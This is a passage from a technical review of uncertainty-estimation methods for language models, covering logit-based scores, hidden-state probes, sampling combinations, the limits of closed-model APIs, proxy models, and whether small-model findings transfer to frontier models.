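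The researchers used the same answers to build the reference distribution and to measure AUROC. This probably inflated the unlabelled version's results only slightly, since that version doesn't use correctness labels. The score is less reliable for answers shorter than ten tokens, which include many answers to factual questions.

### Logit Magnitude

The softmax function discards some information. The logits 3, 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as 13, 12 and 10, because only the differences matter. Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, propose a score, Logit Magnitude, that uses the size of the logits. For each token, it takes the K largest logits, ignores any that are negative, and calculates their Euclidean norm:

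$$u_t = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(\ell_t^{(k)},0\big)^2}$$

(The preprint's text describes this norm, but its printed formula adds up the positive logits instead.) The two sets of logits above would give 3.6 and 20.3. An answer's score is the average of its M highest token scores, and a higher score means more uncertainty.

In Zhu and colleagues' data, larger logits tended to accompany wrong answers for Gemma and Qwen models, but hardly at all for a small Llama 3 model. They argue that tokens with strong evidence influence the answer most, so their reliability matters most. This does not explain why the logits should be larger when the answer is wrong. The relationship is an observed pattern in some models, so a user should check that it holds before relying on the score.

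Logit Magnitude can also stop before the answer is complete. The method keeps a list of the M highest-scoring tokens and stops once W tokens in a row do not enter it. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting M to 5 or 10 and W to about twice M. With M = 5 and W = 10, the first five tokens fill the list, so the method can stop at token 15 at the earliest.

They also prove that the loss from stopping early depends on how much an ideal estimate would have changed over the rest of the text. The important tokens may come early in a short factual answer, but the model may change its answer near the end of a long chain of reasoning. If the token scores had no trend over the text, the rule with M = 5 and W = 10 would stop within the first 100 tokens more than 98% of the time, long before a 4,000-token chain reached its answer.

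### Probes on hidden states

A probe predicts uncertainty from a hidden state, so it needs white-box access. Kossen and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes in 2024. To train one, researchers sample several answers to each training question, compute the semantic entropy and label it as high or low. They then fit a linear classifier

$$\hat{q} = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where h is the hidden state at one layer and one token position, σ is the logistic function, and q̂ is the estimated probability that semantic entropy is high. If the position is the last token of the prompt, the score is available before the model starts its answer, at almost no extra cost.

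Probes move repeated sampling from use to training. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained on 4,000 questions with 32 sampled answers each, or 128,000 generations, for each model and question set. A service that would otherwise draw ten samples per question would offset these generations after 12,800 questions. If each generation contained 4,000 tokens of reasoning, the training data would take about half a billion tokens. Phillips and colleagues point out that developers often generate many answers per prompt anyway when they train models by reinforcement learning, and could reuse them.

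A second kind of probe predicts directly whether the answer will be correct. It needs only one answer per training question, but someone has to grade each answer.

Phillips and colleagues' own method, Semantic Self-Distillation, predicts a whole distribution of meanings. An embedding model converts each sampled answer into a vector, which the researchers compress to 16 dimensions. A small neural network takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt and outputs a mixture of up to ten Gaussian distributions over these vectors. Training makes the sampled answers as probable as possible under the mixture, so it needs neither grades nor an entailment model.

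The uncertainty score is the order-2 Rényi entropy of the mixture. The equivalent for separate meanings with probabilities p_k is −ln Σp_k², so the Sotorasib shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would give −ln 0.46, or 0.78. This entropy has an exact formula for Gaussian mixtures, so the method doesn't need to sample from the mixture.

The table gives AUROCs averaged over seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. MMLU is a set of exam questions on many subjects, used here without the answer options.

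| Method | What it reads | Training target | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 sampled answers | None | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Correctness probe | Hidden state | Graded answers | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden state | Semantic entropy | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Semantic Self-Distillation | Hidden state | Sampled answers as vectors | 0.708 | 0.623 |

On TriviaQA, the semantic entropy probe kept most of the advantage of sampling, but the more elaborate Semantic Self-Distillation did clearly worse than either simple probe. Phillips and colleagues emphasize that it matches the spread of the 32 sampled vectors, but that comparison uses 16 dimensions, where the spread had an AUROC of 0.699 on TriviaQA. With 128 dimensions, the spread reached 0.757, while the best result for Semantic Self-Distillation fell to 0.703.

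The predicted distribution can also score a particular answer. These scores distinguished the model's answer from an answer to a different question with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.99, which could help detect mix-ups in a database of stored answers. They were much worse at distinguishing the model's right answers from its wrong ones, with AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.62. This may be because the vectors separate unrelated answers easily but place similar ones, such as KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D, close together.

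For some models, the network could barely predict how much the sampled answers would vary. Phillips and colleagues recommend checking its predictions on held-out questions before using the method. Making the network wider or deeper hardly improved them, which suggests that the prompt's hidden state does not contain enough information. A reasoning model does much of its computation after reading the prompt, so a probe on that hidden state may miss even more.

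Sampling misses errors that the model repeats every time. A correctness probe, trained on graded answers, can still give such a question a low score if the hidden state differs systematically from those for questions the model answers correctly. This may partly explain why the correctness probe did better than semantic entropy on MMLU.

### Probes on new domains

A probe trained on one kind of question may not work on another. Phillips and colleagues trained Semantic Self-Distillation on one of their two question sets and tested it on the other, using three models. Average AUROC was 0.684 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.728 when the method was trained on TriviaQA itself, and 0.588 on MMLU, compared with 0.641 when it was trained on MMLU. The drop on MMLU removed more than a third of the method's advantage over chance, though Phillips and colleagues describe both losses as limited.

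Zhu and colleagues tested larger changes of domain with MetaUE, an estimator that predicts Logit Magnitude from the prompt alone. A text encoder with 2 billion parameters converts the prompt into a vector, and a small trained network predicts the score from that vector. Training needs no graded answers, but the language model has to generate at least part of an answer for each training prompt. Once trained, MetaUE needs no access to the language model.

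MetaUE was tested on three question sets: CoQA, NewsQA (questions about news articles) and emrQA (questions about medical records). For Qwen3.5-4B, a MetaUE trained on CoQA scored about the same on NewsQA as one trained on NewsQA itself (0.715 against 0.717). On emrQA it scored only 0.618, compared with 0.733 for one trained on medical records. A version trained on NewsQA scored 0.545 on emrQA, close to chance. An organization with specialized documents would therefore need to train its own version or use a score that needs no training.

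MetaUE also transferred between language models, though less well in one direction. When applied to Qwen3.5-4B, a version trained on Gemma4-4B's scores came within about 0.01 of one trained on Qwen3.5-4B's own scores. Transfer from Qwen3.5-4B to Gemma4-4B lost about 0.04 to 0.06.

### Four amounts of generation compared

Zhu and colleagues compared estimators that use several generations, one generation, part of one, or only the prompt. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-4B. The second method in the table is a consistency score adapted from SelfCheckGPT, and the Logit Magnitude results are for the version that stops early. Both sampling methods used about ten times as many tokens as one answer, which implies ten generations.

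| Estimator | Tokens per CoQA question | CoQA, AURAC | NewsQA, AUROC | emrQA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 195.9 | 0.575 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Consistency score | 195.9 | 0.561 | 0.766 | 0.601 |
| Logit Magnitude | 16.3 | 0.603 | 0.750 | 0.770 |
| MetaUE | 0 | 0.564 | 0.717 | 0.733 |

AURAC is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the most uncertain answers are removed one by one. It depends on the model's accuracy, so it can compare methods only on the same set of answers.

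On CoQA, early-stopped Logit Magnitude used a twelfth as many tokens as semantic entropy and had a higher AURAC. Semantic entropy was ahead by 0.011 on NewsQA, and Logit Magnitude was ahead by 0.103 on emrQA. Calculating Logit Magnitude from the full answer gave almost the same results, with an AURAC of 0.604 on CoQA and an AUROC of 0.751 on NewsQA.

The other four single-generation scores were less consistent. On CoQA, LogTokU, which also uses logits, had an AURAC of 0.587, ahead of semantic entropy, while the other three had 0.520 to 0.543. For Gemma4-4B on NewsQA, the four scores' AUROCs ranged from 0.462, which is worse than chance, to 0.711, compared with 0.612 for semantic entropy. The quality of an estimate from model internals therefore depends heavily on the score used.

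Nearly all of the token savings come from using one generation instead of ten. Stopping that generation early saved only another 3.1 of 19.4 tokens per answer on CoQA, 4.0 of 15.7 on NewsQA and 5.1 of 43.3 on emrQA. With answers this short, stopping early helps very little, and only when the application abandons a doubtful answer. If the user still needs the full answer, the model has to generate the remaining tokens anyway.

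MetaUE is more useful in this respect, because an application could send a difficult question to a stronger model before generating anything. The table's zero for MetaUE excludes the compute its 2-billion-parameter encoder uses to read the prompt. A comparison at equal compute should include this, especially when prompts contain a whole news article or medical record.

Zhu and colleagues' grading method makes the accuracy results less certain. They counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, was above 0.3. If the reference is "KRAS G12C", the wrong answer "KRAS G12D" shares one of two words, so it scores 0.5 and counts as correct, but a correct 12-word sentence containing the reference scores 0.29 and counts as wrong. Long answers are therefore more likely to count as wrong, regardless of whether they are correct.

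Logit Magnitude may benefit from length bias in the grading. Once an answer has at least M tokens, adding more can raise the average of its M highest token scores but can't lower it. Longer answers therefore tend to get higher uncertainty scores, and the grading also tends to mark them wrong. It is unclear how much of the reported AUROC comes from length. Phillips and colleagues used a language model as the judge, partly because earlier research had found that it was the least biased by length of the common grading methods.

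The method also failed for the Llama 3 models. On emrQA, it had an AURAC of 0.552 with the 3-billion-parameter version and 0.548 with the 8-billion-parameter version, while self-certainty, a score that uses token probabilities, had 0.600 and 0.602. Zhu and colleagues think that training with human feedback made Llama 3's distributions equally sharp for right and wrong medical answers. They suggest softening the logits by temperature scaling as a possible remedy. But a single temperature cannot improve AUROC, because it divides every Logit Magnitude by the same number and leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged.

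The tests on larger models, of up to 35 billion parameters, compared Logit Magnitude only with other single-generation scores and MetaUE. The comparison with sampling therefore depends on two models with 4 billion parameters each, and on answers that averaged between 16 and 43 tokens. It shows that one short answer can contain as much usable evidence as ten, but it provides little information about long reasoning, where sampling uses the most compute and a replacement that uses less would be most valuable.

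### Combining token probabilities with samples

CoCoA, the method that Vashurin and colleagues propose, multiplies a single-generation score by the answer's average disagreement with N samples:

$$u_{\text{CoCoA}} = u_{\text{info}}(y)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-g(y,y_i)\big)$$

Here y is the user's answer, the y_i are the samples, and g is a similarity score between 0 and 1 from a small language model. The first factor, u_info, can be NLL, perplexity or the average token entropy. Because the method compares each sample only with the user's answer, it needs N comparisons instead of up to N(N−1)/2.

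In the Sotorasib example, six of ten samples agree with the answer KRAS G12C. If g is 1 when a sample has the same meaning as the answer and 0 otherwise, the average disagreement is 0.4. Multiplying this by the short phrase's NLL of 0.51 gives a score of 0.20.

An answer's probability and the agreement among samples can each compensate for a weakness in the other. Samples show whether the remaining probability belongs to paraphrases of the answer or to different answers, which a single probability cannot. Agreement alone doesn't account for how probable the answer was under the model. With few samples, a token probability can also break ties, much as stated confidence did in Del and colleagues' experiments.

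Vashurin and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how much average answer quality improves when the most uncertain answers are left out, on a scale where 0 means no better than leaving out answers at random and 1 is ideal. The table gives the averages for question answering.

| Model | Semantic entropy | NLL | CoCoA with NLL | Perplexity | CoCoA with perplexity |
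|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.397 | 0.395 | 0.484 | 0.532 | 0.571 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.482 | 0.444 | 0.526 | 0.587 | 0.613 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 0.479 | 0.343 | 0.529 | 0.627 | 0.647 |

Replacing NLL with perplexity, which takes no extra compute, improved the result by 0.14 to 0.28, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 from adding samples to perplexity. Perplexity alone also outperformed semantic entropy and CoCoA with NLL. However, the evaluated answer in these tests was the most probable of several samples, so even perplexity required more than one generation. Adding samples helped more in translation, where it improved perplexity's result by 0.05 to 0.06.

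*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) describes CoCoA as a strong upper bound for methods of this kind, but possibly too computationally demanding where users need a fast response.

CoCoA does not solve the problem of repeated errors. If every sample agrees perfectly with a wrong answer, the second factor is 0, and so is the product, however low a probability the model assigned to the answer. If the two scores were added instead, low token probabilities would still raise the total, but Vashurin and colleagues found that multiplying worked better overall. Where repeated errors are common, it would be sensible to also check the single-generation score separately.

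For short factual answers, token probabilities can often replace sampling. Perplexity or G-NLL needs no training and performed about as well as ten samples in several of these studies, so either is worth trying before generating more answers if the application has access to the probabilities. A correctness probe is worth training if there are enough graded questions from the same field and users can run the model themselves.

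Samples still usefully complement model internals when an application already draws them for majority voting, or when the extra accuracy justifies the extra compute. For long reasoning, these studies provide no good evidence that internals can replace sampling. Total NLL mostly measures length, the early-stopping rule would stop too soon, and a probe on the prompt uses only the hidden state from before the reasoning begins.

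## What closed models reveal, and substitutes for what they hide

The strongest commercial models now return little except text, and several no longer let users set the temperature. The table shows what users could access and control in late 2026, according to the companies' documentation.

| Model | Reasoning can be off | Temperature | Logprobs | Visible reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | Only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off | Summary |
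| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off | Summary |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No | No | Summary |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes, except at the two highest effort levels | Default only | No setting listed | Hidden, summary on request |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | Default only | No setting listed | Hidden, summary on request |
| Gemini 4 | No setting listed | Deprecated | Setting exists, supported models not specified | Not specified |

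GPT-5.4 accepts temperature and logprobs only at the reasoning effort "none", its default, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*. At any other effort, a request that includes them returns an error. The same rule applies to the next generation, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists no "none" setting for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so neither model offers temperature or logprobs. That guide does not cover the newer GPT-6.2 models.

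Even with reasoning off, the log-probabilities may be incomplete. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. They could get the log-probability of each generated token, but requests for two or more alternatives per token often failed with a server error. Perplexity can be computed without the alternatives, but the entropy at each token can't. In a later test, GPT-5.4 accepted a request for 20 alternatives, but GPT-5.4-mini still failed.

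Anthropic's rule is stricter because it does not depend on reasoning. On Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature, even when users switch reasoning off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of requests to these models, which always use reasoning. Anthropic also rejects prefilling, in which the user writes the start of an answer for the model to continue.

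Google deprecated the temperature setting of its Gemini interface on 21 July 2026. Google Cloud ignores any temperature the user sends to two models released that day, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Later generations will return an error instead, according to the software developer Vincent Schmalbach, who cites Google's migration guide. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* date the release of Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon to between 10 and 18 November 2026 and list "low" as the lowest reasoning level for these models. A custom temperature probably either has no effect on Gemini 4 or causes an error.

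Companies rarely explain these restrictions. The OpenAI and Anthropic guides give no reason for removing the temperature setting. Google's *Gemini 3 デベロッパー ガイド*, the Japanese edition of its developer guide, strongly recommends leaving temperature at 1.0 on all Gemini 3 models, although tuning it often helped with earlier models.

Some interfaces can return several answers to one request. The request format in Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* has fields for the number of answers and for logprobs, but individual models may not support them. EvoLink, a vendor's blog, reports that Gemini 3 models do not support multiple answers. Losing this feature matters little for uncertainty estimation, because ten separate requests also give ten samples, and prompt caching removes most of the cost of rereading the prompt.

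### What still works at the default setting

Self-consistency, discrete semantic entropy and verbalized confidence still work. The next table lists what each missing feature rules out.

| Missing feature | Methods that stop working | What a user can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of generated tokens | NLL, perplexity, semantic entropy with sequence probabilities, CoCoA | Discrete semantic entropy |
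| Probabilities of alternative tokens | Token entropy, replacing important tokens | Draw more samples |
| Temperature | A low-temperature main answer, a tuned sampling temperature | Take the most common sampled answer |
| Prefilling | Forcing an answer partway through the reasoning | Ask for the answer at a lower reasoning setting |
| Full reasoning text | Deciding from the reasoning whether to sample again | Ask for a confidence figure |

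Unless the temperature is low, the answer the user sees is itself a random draw. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by generating their main answer at temperature 0.1. Suppose the Sotorasib shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are the model's true probabilities at its default setting. A single answer would then be KRAS G12C 60% of the time, while the most common of ten answers would be KRAS G12C 84% of the time, if ties are broken at random. A user who already pays for ten samples is therefore better off using the most common answer among them.

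A high temperature is useful because it brings out alternatives that a confident model rarely produces. Suppose one token decides the answer, and its three options have probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 at temperature 1. The chance that ten samples all give the first option is 74%. At temperature 2, the probabilities become 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08, and that chance falls to 11%. At temperature 1, it takes 23 samples to have an even chance of seeing an alternative.

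The default setting may also hide rare answers completely. One user in the forum thread wrote that OpenAI had fixed top-p at 0.98 on its GPT-5 models, which would limit sampling to the most probable tokens that together reach 98% of the probability. If the user is right, an answer that depends on a token in the last 2% will never appear, however large N is.

An ignored setting is more dangerous for research than a rejected one because the code runs without an error. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores temperature, so someone who compares temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0 gets two sets of samples from the same distribution and might conclude that temperature makes no difference.

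Providers can also replace the model behind a name. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, Google has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December 2026, and requests for Gemini 4 Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December. A threshold chosen on the old model's samples may then flag far too many or far too few answers, so users need to recalibrate it on the new model.

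Switching reasoning off to obtain logprobs, as on GPT-5.4, means that they describe the answer the model gives without reasoning, which may differ from the one it would reach with reasoning. A sounder use of logprobs is P(True). The user generates the answer with reasoning on, then sends it back with the question for grading with reasoning off, which takes one short extra call. GPT-6 Astra doesn't allow reasoning to be switched off, so a related model that does, such as GPT-6.1 Terra, would have to do the grading.

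Users of closed models can still vary the prompt. Ding exposed some of GPT-4.1's consistent errors by shuffling the answer options. Rewording an open question serves the same purpose, but it can also change the question's meaning.

### Who can read what

Outside users of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 get the answer and at most a summary of the reasoning, which OpenAI offers as an option in its interface. A summary leaves out much of what a text-based score would use, such as hesitations and abandoned approaches.

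Special approval does not necessarily give users more access to a model's internals. Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos 5.2 to organizations that pass a verification program, but the model has the same baseline settings as Fable 5.2. As with Fable 5.2, users cannot change the temperature or switch reasoning off.

Evaluators under contract with a developer may have access to the full reasoning, logprobs or hidden states even when customers do not, depending on their agreement. They should say which signals went into any uncertainty score they report, because outside users may be unable to reproduce it.

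The developer has white-box access to its own frontier model, so it can compute all single-generation scores. It could publish a confidence figure with each answer without revealing any logprobs.

Google now sells something similar, Gemini Decision 1, which it released on 11 November 2026. The model makes yes-or-no, categorical and rubric-based decisions without output tokens, and Google describes these decisions as calibrated. A user could submit a question with another model's answer and ask whether it is right. The result would be Gemini Decision 1's assessment of that answer, so users should check its calibration on their own questions before relying on it.

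### Training an open model to imitate a closed one

Users who cannot read a model's probabilities can estimate them with a proxy model, an open model whose probabilities they can read. One way to make the proxy resemble the closed model is to train it on the closed model's answers:

1. Send the closed model a large set of questions and store its answers.
2. Fine-tune an open model so that it gives those answers high probability.
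3. For a new question, generate one answer with the closed model.
4. Give the question and answer to the proxy, and read the probability it assigns to each token.

The closed model then generates only once per new question. The proxy reads the answer in a single pass, which is much faster than writing it. Alternatively, the user can sample ten answers from the proxy and compute their semantic entropy. This takes more generations, but only from a small model.

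Like a probe, a proxy reduces the total number of samples only after it has replaced as many as its training data required. If training takes 20,000 answers and the proxy replaces ten extra samples per question, it breaks even after 2,000 questions. The proxy may need a new training set if the closed model is replaced.

A standard identity shows what the proxy's score measures. Let p be the closed model's distribution over answers to a question x, and q the proxy's. If the closed model writes the answers and the proxy scores them, the average score is

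$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[-\ln q(y\mid x)\big] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

H(p) is the closed model's entropy, which is the quantity the user wants. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The proxy therefore overestimates the closed model's entropy on average, and the overestimate is largest on the questions where the proxy imitates the closed model worst.

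Suppose the closed model gives the three Sotorasib answers probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, and the proxy gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The closed model's entropy is 0.22, but the average score is 0.72, so more than two-thirds of the apparent uncertainty comes from the mismatch between the two models. Sampling from the proxy would be even more misleading here, since the proxy's entropy is 0.94.

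A constant mismatch would leave AUROC unchanged. A mismatch that varies between questions worsens the ranking, and this variation is likely if the closed model has learned many rare facts that the proxy has not. Fine-tuning the proxy on answers to other questions can help it match the closed model's style and typical caution, but cannot supply those facts.

### Scoring the closed model's own samples

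An open model can also score the closed model's answers without being trained to imitate it, and the UMPIRE method supports this. The user samples N answers from the closed model and runs the open model on the question together with each answer. The open model's token probabilities and hidden states then substitute for the closed model's, which the user cannot see.

Using an open model to read a closed model's answers does not reduce the number of answers the closed model must generate. With N = 10, the user still pays for ten answers, and the open model adds ten reading passes. The method may give a better uncertainty score from the same samples, so it should be compared with self-consistency and discrete semantic entropy computed from exactly those answers.

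The open model scores only meanings that the closed model produced, which limits its errors, but its probabilities can still distort the result. In the earlier sample of six KRAS G12C answers, three KRAS G12D answers and one EGFR answer, suppose the open model confuses the two mutations and gives each G12C answer a normalized probability of 0.2, each G12D answer 0.5, and the EGFR answer 0.1. The cluster totals are then 1.2, 1.5 and 0.1, which gives shares of 0.43, 0.54 and 0.04.

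The entropy of these shares is 0.82, close to the 0.90 from plain counting, so the uncertainty score looks reasonable. However, the cluster with the largest share is now the wrong mutation. A user who weights samples with an open model should still choose the answer by counting.

### Two small models that read the reasoning

A pair of small open models can score a larger model's chain of reasoning by counting divergent tokens, the tokens that the two small models give substantially different probabilities. Each small model reads the text in one pass and assigns a probability to every token the larger model wrote. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.55 for the same token are close, while 0.6 and 0.05 would make it divergent under any sensible threshold.

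Comparing two models helps separate difficult reasoning from unusual wording. A rare name has low probability under both models, so it raises both perplexities without creating a gap between them. A step that has high probability under only one model is more likely to depend on knowledge or skill.

The larger model generates only once, and the small models generate nothing. By the earlier rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token, two 2-billion-parameter models together need about 32 trillion operations to read 4,000 tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 64 trillion to write them, and a frontier model presumably needs far more.

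The number of divergent tokens depends on the length of the text. If 2% of tokens diverge, a chain of 4,000 tokens has 80 divergent tokens and a chain of 8,000 has 160. Models often reason longer about hard questions, so a raw count could predict errors only because it reflects length. Any test of the method should include the total number of tokens as a baseline score, which takes no extra compute.

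Access is a bigger obstacle, because outside users of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 can't see the reasoning that these small models would take as input. Users could score the summary instead, but a separate process may have produced it, and its wording may not reflect where the model was unsure. The method is therefore better suited to open-weight reasoning models, and to developers and evaluators who can read the full reasoning.

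### Whose uncertainty a proxy measures

The main objection to all these substitutes is that they measure the proxy's uncertainty rather than the closed model's. A small model may be uncertain about a question that the closed model answers correctly every time, or confident about one that the closed model gets wrong.

Suppose a closed model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. The proxy gives high confidence to 500 of the 900 correct answers and 20 of the 100 wrong ones. With only these two levels of confidence, the AUROC is 0.68, so the proxy carries some information. But it flags the remaining 480 answers, and only 80 of them are wrong. A reviewer who checked the flagged answers would read six on average for each error found, and would miss the 20 errors that were not flagged.

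Zhu and colleagues' experiments with MetaUE provide some evidence that one model can predict another's uncertainty. On news questions, MetaUE's encoder did almost as well as a score computed from the answering model's logits. But the encoder was trained on scores that require white-box access, which closed models don't provide. A user could instead train the encoder on the discrete semantic entropy of sampled answers.

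MetaUE also transferred between two language models with small losses in performance, perhaps because questions that are hard for one model are often hard for another. But both models had about 4 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence that a model of that size can stand in for a frontier model, where the gap in knowledge between the two is much wider.

Other results count against proxies. The link between large logits and wrong answers differed between model families, so a signal that works in the proxy may not exist in the closed model. Even a proxy that imitated the closed model perfectly would miss self-consistent errors, as sampling does, because it would give the repeated wrong answer a probability close to 1.

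When a closed model consistently gives the same wrong answer, a proxy that hasn't been trained to imitate it can help detect the error. If the closed model always answers KRAS G12D, ten samples give an entropy of 0. An open model might give that answer a probability of only 0.2, for a negative log probability of 1.61, which would flag the error. Training the proxy to imitate the closed model makes it better at estimating that model's uncertainty, but less useful as an independent check on the answer.

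Users who have graded answers from the closed model can avoid part of this conflict by training a classifier to predict whether the model was right. The classifier uses the proxy's probabilities and hidden states as inputs and the grades as labels. Grading takes effort, and the classifier may fail on new domains, as other probes do. A test should compare it with a classifier that sees only the question, to show that it has learned about the answer and not just the topic.

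### Choosing among text-only methods

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* compares 24 methods on four models and four dataset settings. No method was best across all of them, so it is risky to choose one by its average rank alone.

One method could be better than the others even though none won every comparison. If each method ran on all 16 combinations of model and setting, a method with an independent 80% chance of winning each one would win all 16 less than 3% of the time. The size of the differences between methods matters more than the number of wins.

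Verbalized confidence is the natural method to try first because it needs few calls. A model can state its confidence with its answer, which takes no extra calls, or in reply to a short follow-up question, which takes one. Self-consistency at N = 10 takes nine extra calls if the user's answer comes from the samples and ten if it does not. Discrete semantic entropy takes the same number, plus the comparisons between answers.

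The extra calls do not always improve the ranking much. In Del and colleagues' experiments, self-consistency with eight generations beat verbalized confidence with one generation by 0.08 in mathematics, but by only 0.02 in the other sciences and 0.03 in the humanities. The mean of the two scores with two generations did better than either. It also works on every interface in the first table because it uses neither temperature nor logprobs. The experiments used open models, so a user of a closed frontier model should repeat the comparison on that model.

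Such a test needs many graded answers. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers and a true AUROC of 0.75, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.07. Scoring the same answers with both methods makes the comparison more precise, but small differences will still be hard to detect. A model that is wrong 10% of the time has to answer about 1,000 questions to produce 100 errors, and someone has to grade every answer.

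## Whether results from small models hold for frontier models

Most of the evidence on uncertainty estimation comes from models far smaller than frontier models. A study of small models may show that one method beats another, that a method reaches a certain AUROC, that a certain number of samples is enough, or that a certain threshold separates reliable answers from doubtful ones. Each of these conclusions needs to be tested separately on larger models, because any one of them can hold there while the others fail.

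### Why studies use small models

Repeated sampling from a frontier model is expensive, especially when each response includes long reasoning, while a researcher who already has a GPU can run an 8-billion-parameter model for little more than the cost of electricity.

White-box methods also need weights that fit in the available hardware's memory. At the common precision of 16 bits per parameter, a billion parameters take up 2 gigabytes. A model with 8 billion parameters fits on one GPU, while a model with 70 billion needs 140 gigabytes, most of the memory on the two GPUs that Zhao and colleagues used.

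Small models also make more mistakes, and testing an error detector requires mistakes. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) point out that questions hard enough for strong models are costly to write and soon become easy. GPQA cost about $120,000 to build. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, the accuracy of frontier models rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year of its release.

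The table lists the open models in the main studies of sampling and its substitutes.

| Subject | Study | Billions of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Kuhn and colleagues | 2.7–30 |
| Semantic entropy | Farquhar and colleagues | 7–70 |
| Unseen meanings | McCabe and colleagues | 3.8–12 |
| Unseen meanings | Pan and colleagues | Up to 8 |
| Repeated errors | Tan and colleagues | 1–72 |
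| Repeated errors | Althoubi | 8 and 32 |
| Bayesian estimates | Ciosek and colleagues | 3–24 |
| Bayesian estimates | Sun and colleagues | 7–24 |
| Stated confidence with agreement | Del and colleagues | 8–30 |
| Sampling after a doubtful answer | Xiong and colleagues | 7–32 |
| Probability of the greedy answer | Aichberger and colleagues | 7–70 |
| Token probabilities with samples | Vashurin and colleagues | 7–8 |
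| Probes | Phillips and colleagues | 3–8 |
| Logit Magnitude against sampling | Zhu and colleagues | 4 |
| Networks of entailments | Zhao and colleagues | 4–70 |
| Comparison of 21 methods | Ou and colleagues | 1–4, and DeepSeek-V3 (671) |

Only a few of these studies test models as large as 70 billion parameters, and those that focus on reasoning use models of up to about 30 billion. DeepSeek-V3 is much larger, but Ou and colleagues used it as a black box even though its weights are public. Among closed models, Ding tested GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Farquhar and colleagues ran a small experiment with GPT-4.

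### The ranking of methods changes

The best method for a small model may not be the best for a large one, because larger models are better at judging their own answers. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) tested twelve open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, that answer questions about images. The AUROC of P(True) averaged 0.66 for the 2-billion-parameter models, 0.71 for those with 7 or 8 billion, and 0.75 for those with 26 billion or more.

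The best sampling method in that study was Kernel Language Entropy, a variant of semantic entropy that uses graded similarity between answers instead of grouping them into separate clusters. With ten samples, its AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.75 at all three sizes. On long answers from the largest models, P(True), which needs only one short extra pass through the model, had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for Kernel Language Entropy.

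Ou and colleagues found a similar reversal between two very small models. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than P(True) for Qwen3-1.7B (0.70 against 0.65) but a much lower one for Qwen3-4B (0.75 against 0.86).

Testing on small models can rule out the method that works best on a frontier model. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared 16 uncertainty estimation methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen-2.5-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. One method shows the model its answer again and asks for the probability that it is right. On factual questions with one correct answer, this method had the lowest AUROC of the 16 on Llama 8B (0.69) and Gemma (0.72). On GPT-4.1 it had the highest, at 0.92, and the next best method had 0.79.

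But this advantage did not carry over to OpenAI's later models. In a smaller experiment, the same researchers tested stated confidence and four sampling methods on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. The table uses the same kind of scale as Vashurin and colleagues' results, from 0 (no better than leaving out answers at random) to 1 (ideal).

| Model | Stated confidence, one valid answer | Best sampling method, one valid answer | Stated confidence, mixed questions | Best sampling method, mixed questions |
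|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

The mixed set adds questions with several valid answers and questions too vague to answer. For each of the three models, the method that did best on questions with one valid answer did not do best on the mixed set. The ranking of methods therefore depends on the kind of question as well as the model.

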